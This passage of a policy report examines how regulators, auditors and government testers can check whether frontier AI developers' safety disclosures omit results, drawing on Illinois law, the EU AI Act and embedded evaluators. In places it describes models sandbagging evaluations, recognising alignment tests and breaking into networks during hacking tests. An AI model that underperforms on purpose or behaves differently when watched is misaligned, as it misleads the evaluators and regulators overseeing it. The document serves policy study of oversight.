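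The audit covers section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal use, as well as the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so on a plain reading the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident, though she would check whether it followed its own procedure for identifying and responding to them. Another provision suggests otherwise, because it lets companies comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well.

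The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published, though it may set conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read them on its premises. It is debatable whether these materials include computing logs. An auditor could argue that she can't confirm that a summary covers every assessment without a log of all test runs, and the developer could reply that its own list of assessments is enough. The auditor has the better argument, because the act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and in financial auditing those standards call for testing completeness. But there are no agreed detailed standards for AI audits yet, and the audit provision doesn't say who would settle the dispute.

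The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. This may be the most useful part for a regulator worried about omissions, because it should show whether the auditor started from the logs or only from the company's report.

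The act entitles state officials who request the report only to a redacted version. It sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. A developer that fails to hire an auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

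### The White House Accord

Some audits may begin sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

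The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration agreed on some with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor's work has no deadline. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so companies and auditors may have to sign contracts without knowing what the auditor will measure the company against.

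All of this is voluntary. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't say what auditors must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) gives the auditor's purpose as "to monitor model safety".

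The Accord's auditors check whether a company's controls work, which they could do well without comparing a disclosure with the company's records. They report to the board committee, so a regulator might not see their findings. Their work could still help regulators indirectly, because their working papers would be records made outside the team that writes the company's disclosures, and the AI Office could request them from a company that keeps copies. If an auditor had noted a successful hacking test that the Model Report omits, the AI Office would have proof that the report is incomplete.

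### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the Illinois act and the Accord, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, as well as access, which AI evaluators need as much as money. METR, for example, could examine the agents that broke into Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access. NPR reports that AI companies have more power than the evaluators who assess them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models.

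This pressure is a bigger problem for finding omissions than for finding errors. If an auditor repeats a reported test and gets a very different score, she can hardly ignore it. But when she searches for omissions, she has to decide how many runs to sample, which groups to examine and whether to believe the developer's explanation for a missing run, and she can favor the company in each decision without writing anything false.

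The best-known warning is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the firm as looking the other way rather than upsetting a valuable client. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year. Its accounts had been incomplete, because it had hidden large debts in partnerships that it left out of them.

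One reply is to restrict conflicts of interest. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the audit's results. California will go further in some respects, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). From 2029, or perhaps earlier because the governor has moved some deadlines forward, its registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But California does not require AI developers to have an audit.

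Under these rules, the auditor still depends on her clients' fees. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the Accord, for equal fees, would earn about 17% of its income from each and exceed both limits. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could take on other kinds of work, or that AI may need a higher limit.

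Rotation limits how familiar an auditor and a client can become. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer. The United States requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. A new auditor of an AI developer might search parts of the logs that her predecessor ignored. But she would need months to learn how the company records its tests, and there are few people to rotate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised AI evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people at the end of 2025.

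An oversight body can also check the auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits and can punish firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The board's record suggests that inspection is necessary but doesn't eliminate inadequate audits. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed, though inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits.

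Independence alone would not have been enough for the auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out to be missing. The Financial Times reported that for three years the auditor, EY, relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An auditor of an AI developer can take a similar precaution by collecting logs directly from the machines, or by asking an outside evaluator for its copy of a report.

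The most thorough response is for a regulator to appoint the auditor and pay her from a fund to which all developers contribute. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues say the evidence on these options is limited and don't choose among them, but for high assurance they require that the money come from someone other than the audited company. An audit that the developer pays for, as Illinois allows, could not meet that standard however much access the auditor had.

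The best evidence for independent appointment comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

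The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the appointment method from that of the repeated measurements. It also tested whether auditors reported readings honestly, which concerns correctness rather than completeness. A pollution auditor can measure a chimney's emissions herself, but an AI auditor looking for an omitted test needs the developer's logs, whoever appoints her. Illinois gives her a qualified legal right to the logs, while under the Accord her access depends on her contract with the developer.

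## The view that government should test models and work inside the companies

Some people would rather give government officials the right to inspect AI developers directly. Officials could test a developer's models and, under the more ambitious proposals, work in its offices year-round. Regulators would then rely less on the company's own report or on an auditor the company pays.

Suppose again that a developer ran eleven hacking tests and left the successful one out of its report. Government testers who give the model good tools and plenty of time may see it break into a network, and so learn of the ability even though no document mentions it. Testing works equally well if the developer never ran the eleventh test and doesn't know what its model can do, a case in which searching the company's records would not reveal the ability.

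A government test that finds an unreported ability doesn't prove that the report omits results the developer had, because the developer may honestly have missed the ability. Someone also has to find out whether the developer ran the test itself. An official who works inside the company is well placed to do this, because she can see which databases the engineers use, attend the safety team's reviews of its results, and ask why a test she heard about is missing from a draft of the report. An auditor who visits once a year may not hear about the test at all.

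Governments also have knowledge and resources that companies lack. OpenAI's proposal for American legislation, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Few people at an AI company could judge whether a model's advice would really help an attacker, but a government weapons expert can.

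### What Article 92 allows

The EU already has the power to test models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. One ground is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission therefore has to request information before it tests on this ground. If a developer replies that it ran ten hacking tests and an insider reports an eleventh, the Commission could reasonably call the reply insufficient and evaluate the model.

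The other ground is to investigate systemic risks, and it applies only to models that have them. The Act mentions a formal alert from the scientific panel as a reason to begin, but the words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office doesn't have to wait for one. It also doesn't have to send questions first. The office could therefore start testing the most capable models without first finding fault with any document.

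The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts, who must follow rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing, which would be a good time to ask which tests the company has run.

The Act's brief provision on access mentions APIs, the interfaces through which software sends a model requests and receives its answers, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also set a minimum speed, which matters because a model that responds slowly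 can make only a few attempts at a problem before the testers run out of time.

The case for such deep access is that testers who use only an API can't tell whether a model is failing or deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its tests were not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk also asked the Commission to guarantee access to versions without safeguards and enough time to evaluate complex models. The final regulation doesn't explicitly guarantee either. Employee-level access should cover versions without safeguards if employees use them, but the regulation leaves the Commission to work out the length of each evaluation case by case.

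The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that could track its testers, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, as Uuk points out, a developer could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. It could also see which ability the testers were close to uncovering and quickly add a missing result to its Model Report. But developers also use logs to notice when an agent strays outside a test, and some of the break-ins of summer 2026 began in hacking tests. A Commission team that tested hacking without the developer's logs would need good monitoring of its own.

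These powers cover access to a model, and a log of the developer's past tests is not obviously part of the model. A company could refuse to open the log under Article 92. The Commission could reply that it needs the log to assess compliance, or request the log under Article 91 and rely on the company to send all of it. Neither article lets officials search a developer's offices or stay in them. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. That may be the closest it can get to having someone on site. Interviews could be quite useful, because an engineer who ran the tests would find it harder to avoid saying how many there were than a lawyer drafting a written answer would.

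### Proposals for staff on site

Hungary wants the EU to go further and create a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, which its government proposed in an informal paper circulated in October 2026. The experts could take part while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess the model's risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work, according to remarks by Hungary's technology minister reported in 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, citing Politico, reports that Hungary wants the evaluators to be vetted and hold security clearances. Companies would have to let them in, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

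Most of these companies are in the United States or China, so the EU can't simply post officials to their offices. It could try to require companies to admit its officials as a condition of selling a model in Europe.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An earlier Senate bill would require developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another proposal before Congress is closer to auditing. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER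 Act* (2026), private organisations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers.

So far, the outsiders working inside the companies have come from private organisations, at the companies' invitation. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay offering outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). One of his reasons concerned the completeness of Anthropic's disclosures. The company's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

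The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without editorial control, and Anthropic could redact sensitive details but not findings it simply disliked. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation.

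By then six people from METR had started work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This openness may be more useful than the laptops for finding omissions, because an unreported test is more likely to come up in conversation than in reply to a request for documents.

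OpenAI promised similar access in September, but the terms it agreed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will see selected models, along with the training data and evaluation results relevant to their assessment. They can question researchers, but can publish what the researchers tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, they may report the refusal. If OpenAI decides which evaluation results are relevant, Apollo will have trouble noticing any that OpenAI left out.

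Employees may also be wary of talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can bargain over the terms. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* also mentions a proposal to have company employees observe the evaluators. An engineer would probably hesitate to mention an awkward test in front of a colleague.

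### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant site. Its rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. The inspectors read new entries in the plant's record of faults every day, so they start from source records, as an auditor does when she traces test runs from the logs. Like some auditors, they must rotate, and they leave a site after about seven years.

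This didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's records had mentioned acid deposits on the lid for years. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the regulator should have noticed the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information. The operator had misled the regulator about its past inspections of the lid, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. So a company can mislead a regulator even when the regulator has people on site with access to the relevant records.

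Anthropic prefers a comparison with banks, where regulators keep examiners in the largest firms. Barr (2025), in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, cites research that banks under more oversight are safer than others and just as profitable. Barr is a governor of the Federal Reserve, which itself supervises banks, and the finding is about losses rather than disclosure. In a discouraging case for disclosure, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives in 2012, while one of its regulators had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted data on the portfolio from its routine reports to that regulator. The examiners could have asked for the data, but nobody had told them how large the portfolio had become.

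METR's team of six is far smaller than a team of sixty-five examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. If a model's log contains 20,000 test runs and each takes half an hour to review carefully, six people would need 10,000 hours in total, or about eleven months of full-time work. They would have to choose which runs to examine, as any auditor does, but they can learn from the employees around them which ones are worth the time.

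### How access has gone so far

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but has no power to punish developers, has had better access than the European Commission. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) recounts that the institute published its own test results within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. A regulator would want to compare a result like that with the developer's report. But the institute did not get access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release, though it did test an early version of the next one, Mythos 5.2.

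In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Voluntary testing also makes completeness harder to check, because a developer that can refuse a test can also choose which version of the model the testers see.

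The Commission had less success before its powers took effect. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say whether it had asked for it. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative, and the Commission had to decide which of its departments and agencies would use it. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

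Article 92 would probably not have given the Commission access to Mythos even if it had already applied. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. tportal's *Moćan Anthropicov AI alat zasad rezerviran za SAD*, drawing on Politico, likewise reported in April that the EU can't regulate a tool that is not on its market. Anthropic had named twelve American technology companies as partners and given access to about 40 other organisations that it did not name. If some of the unnamed organisations were European, the Commission could have argued that giving them access put the model on the market. But if a developer does not offer its most dangerous model to European customers, European testers may not get access to it either.

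### What a failed test leaves open

If the Commission does get access and the model fails every hacking test, that is some evidence that the developer has nothing to hide, but how much depends on how hard the testers tried. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem, there is a 37% chance that it will fail 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once, even with no better tools than the testers had.

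A regulator can roughly estimate how much its tests reduce the chance that a developer has left something out. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability missing from the report, and that its tests would reveal such an ability 60% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. If the tests would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. Nobody knows the true detection rate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex.

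A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though the figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, and a model that suspects its hacking skills are being tested may still try its best.

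It also means that a government test is a weaker check on the developer's results than it appears. If a model underperforms whenever its input looks like a test, the developer and the government will get the same falsely reassuring results. More testers won't solve this, but access to the model's internal reasoning and to records of its behavior in ordinary use might. People inside the company can most easily get both.

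### Who would do the work

The AI Office's safety unit, which has roughly 40 people, had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. If the Commission put six people, as many as METR has at Anthropic, into each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36 of the unit's staff. That would leave about four people to read Model Reports and deal with Chinese developers.

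Hiring more technical experts is difficult because the companies pay much better. The UK institute offers them double the normal civil service salary, which the government makes possible by classing the cost as research spending. Farrell recommends that the Commission look for similar solutions, since its technology specialists work on contracts that must be renewed every year and can't last more than six years. Even the British salaries don't always keep people from leaving. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has worked with both governments, says in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that several officials he was working with suddenly quit and went to OpenAI. In the United States, a draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes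 new federal AI governance framework*.

The Commission could appoint outside experts to cover its staff shortage, but it would be recruiting from the same few hundred specialists the companies want as evaluators. METR, for example, already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An expert who has recently worked under contract for a developer may also fail the Commission's independence test, and the people who know best where a company keeps its test results have usually worked there.

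## The view that larger disclosures do not bring more assurance

Fines, audits and government tests can all give regulators more of a developer's information, but some people doubt that regulators need more. Many of them work in the AI industry and would rather report on a short list of items set by industry standards. Others are critics of the industry who think a complete disclosure is worth little while developers decide what is relevant.

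### The case for narrower duties

Broad disclosure duties take up the time of the people who test the models, because few others can explain how an evaluation worked. Christoph (2026) points out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that a company that sells worldwide may have to write up the same work differently for each government. Each detailed report also creates another place from which trade secrets can leak. And if regulators judge companies by their documents, a company that writes 300 pages about mediocre tests may look more diligent than one that writes 30 pages about better tests.

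In March 2025, Google asked the US government to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements" and gave the EU's plans as an example, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. It preferred market-driven technical standards, and wanted a company's home government to test the models that matter for national security so that other countries could rely on the results. OpenAI wanted its cooperation with government to be voluntary, and asked for protection from state laws in return.

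The companies have since moved towards formal standards. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Companies would at first submit models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling them. In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

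Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up their own standards body, with or without the Trump administration (Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026)). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)).

None of this is a joint demand for less disclosure. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a body like FINRA. A committee of the British Parliament questioned four companies in October. Anthropic's head of Europe said that rules should be mandatory, and an OpenAI vice-president said that some elements should be, starting with incident reports. Google DeepMind's representative said only that standards were the company's priority, and Meta's praised Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's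 *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Of the four answers, OpenAI's is the closest to a narrow legal duty.

A narrow standard would make some omissions much easier to notice. Suppose the standards body named twelve hacking tests and fixed the tools, time and number of attempts for each. Anyone could then see that a report with eleven results was incomplete, without arguing about which tests were relevant. A small regulator could spend its time repeating two or three of the tests.

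### What narrow duties leave out

Suppose a developer's engineers run another test, with better tools than the standard allows, and the model breaks into a network. The developer can omit this result and still submit a complete report, because the test isn't one of the twelve. Under the EU Code, the same omission would be a breach. The report is easier to check under the narrower duty partly because the developer can lawfully leave out results like this one.

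Even the EU's fairly broad rules generally exclude models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty, which depends on a single definition, may be part of the reason. A clearer definition would end the uncertainty, but if it were also narrower, more incidents would go unreported.

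FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history, partly because of limits on its authority. It regularly examined Madoff's brokerage firm, but he ran the fraud until 2008 through his business of managing clients' money, which FINRA had no authority to oversee. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that its examiners had also come across suspicious facts they should have pursued.

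Who writes the list also matters, because companies could favour tests that their models already pass or that smaller rivals can't afford. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants oversight that makes AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Hassabis's proposal partly meets this aim because it includes government oversight and independent technical experts. Competition law may limit what the companies can agree among themselves. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful in the EU if they don't keep new companies out of the market.

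Governments could address much of the complaint about cost without narrowing disclosure duties. Christoph recommends standardising the documents so that regulators in several countries can accept the same ones. A developer would then write one long report instead of several, but would still have to disclose confidential information.

### Who decides what is relevant

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, starts from the opposite concern, that companies have too much control over what they disclose. The EU Code specifies the stages of a model's development at which a company must provide information, but largely lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, likewise warns that the EU's approach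 gives technology companies a role in governing safety and risks letting them capture the regulator.

Martino Lena's clearest example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may refuse a question in a biology test that it could answer correctly, and whoever scores the test has to decide how to count the refusal. OpenAI published scores with refusals counted as failures and as successes, and relied on the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, excluded refused questions from the score in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

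The table applies all three methods to four of the tests in the system card. OpenAI published the figures in the outer columns. The middle figures follow from these if refused answers earned no credit. The threshold is a level of expert performance that OpenAI uses as a guide.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
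| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Laboratory know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The choice of scoring method changes the outcome only in the test of laboratory know-how. Judging by the scores, the model answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and didn't fully answer the other 16. The model is well below the threshold if those 16 count as failures, but above it under either of the other methods. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to Astra anyway, so this result made little difference, but it could matter a great deal for a model near the boundary.

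Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible and that the company partly disclosed it. She objects that the system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical detail, when it is a judgement about whether overestimating a model is better than underestimating it. She also writes that OpenAI had no obligation to make that distinction. She is right, but the Code does require signatories to describe how they scored each evaluation. A Model Report that gave only the 63.3%, without saying how the company treated refusals, would probably be incomplete. It is much less clear that the company would have to explain why it preferred one method to another.

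Better testing can remove part of the choice. Developers can give the questions to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse. OpenAI did this for some harder biology tests, and SecureBio tested such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But interpreting the results still takes judgement. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score as the main result. It also had to choose the threshold, 0.60, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

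Other choices have little to do with measurement. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but released the model because it regarded Astra's alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. More tests could show how much harder monitoring has become, but people would still have to decide how much is acceptable. Martino Lena's last example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before it promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. She thinks both decisions could have been made in good faith, but that regulators shouldn't have to depend on that.

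### Meeting every requirement without saying much

If companies make these choices, a regulator can receive a report with every required item and still learn little about safety. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous only if it breaks into a test network in more than half of its attempts, and the model succeeds in 40% of them. The developer reports the test, its conditions, the threshold and the result, and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The report is correct and would pass a regulator's check that each item is present, but an attacker who can try five times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.6⁵).

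Some evidence of empty documentation comes from models that anyone can download. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded of these models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a document similar to a system card, and 376 had fields about safety. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how it had been tested or how it had failed.

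Most of these developers had no legal duty to write about safety and no regulator reading the result, so the study is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would fill in a Model Report. It does show that counting sections can be misleading. The study's measure of how thoroughly a card covers safety has a similar weakness. It counts keywords, so a card that mentions biological weapons in a warning scores as well on that topic as one that describes a test.

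Required items can also make the informative ones harder to find. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, so he tries to skip it. An experienced reader can do this, but an official has to read those parts to confirm that the report is complete.

### A list of decisions kept by the regulator

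Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers must make judgements of this kind. The list could follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, the developer would state what it decided and on what principles. The office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies and ask those that regularly differ from the rest to explain why. She argues that officials could draft a first version without waiting for the companies, since all her examples come from public documents.

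Such a list might include entries on how developers treat refusals and when they stop testing. An entry on which test runs count as results would be especially useful for checking completeness. Suppose the developer that ran eleven hacking tests left out the successful one because its policy was to report only tests run with standard tools. It would have to state that policy, and the AI Office could then ask for results with better tools. But if the developer had no such policy and hid the test, its answer could be false, and the AI Office could not tell from the list.

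Somebody still has to check the answers. If the list had 50 entries and six companies each released four models a year, the AI Office would receive 1,200 explanations, or about 32 for each of the 38 staff who work on AI safety. The staff could probably read them all, but they would need test logs, interviews or an insider to find out whether the companies had followed the policies they described.

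Comparing companies would also help less if they all answered alike, because a company that ignored a danger wouldn't stand out if the others ignored it too. Developers hire from the same small group of specialists and read each other's system cards, and a shared industry standard would make their choices even more similar. The office would also have to keep adding to its list, because a developer could make an important decision that the list didn't cover.

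### Where the four views part

The case for relying on penalties is strongest if a capable reader can find signs of an omission in the disclosure itself, because a regulator could then ask about them. Supporters of narrower duties doubt that anyone can do this with a very long report. If they are right, the regulator has to compare the report with something else. Auditors would use the company's own records, while supporters of government testing want to use information the company didn't supply. How much checkers can learn from either source depends partly on what a regulator may conclude when a company cites a study but doesn't hand it over, and on whether the checkers can compare documents in different languages.

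The four views also differ on secrecy. Companies fear that a thorough check would expose their secrets, while supporters of auditing think a few trusted people could see everything without passing it on. Developers also may not know all the facts they are supposed to report, and the more dangers they have missed, the stronger the case for governments to test models themselves.

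## Whether omissions can be found by reading a very large disclosure

Suppose the European Commission asks a developer for every document about a model's hacking tests and receives 200,000 files. At two minutes per file, one official would need about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of work, to read them all. If the log of a successful test is among them, the developer has disclosed it, but the Commission can use it only if someone finds it.

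Lawyers often have to check whether a very large disclosure is complete. In American lawsuits, each side has to search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over, and a large company may have to search millions. The methods lawyers use to check these searches also work on an AI developer's files.

### A review in order

An official who receives the 200,000 files should first copy them to storage that nobody can edit and calculate a hash of each one, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file. Files with matching hashes are exact duplicates, so she needs to read only one of them. If the developer later sends a corrected version, she can compare hashes to see which files changed.

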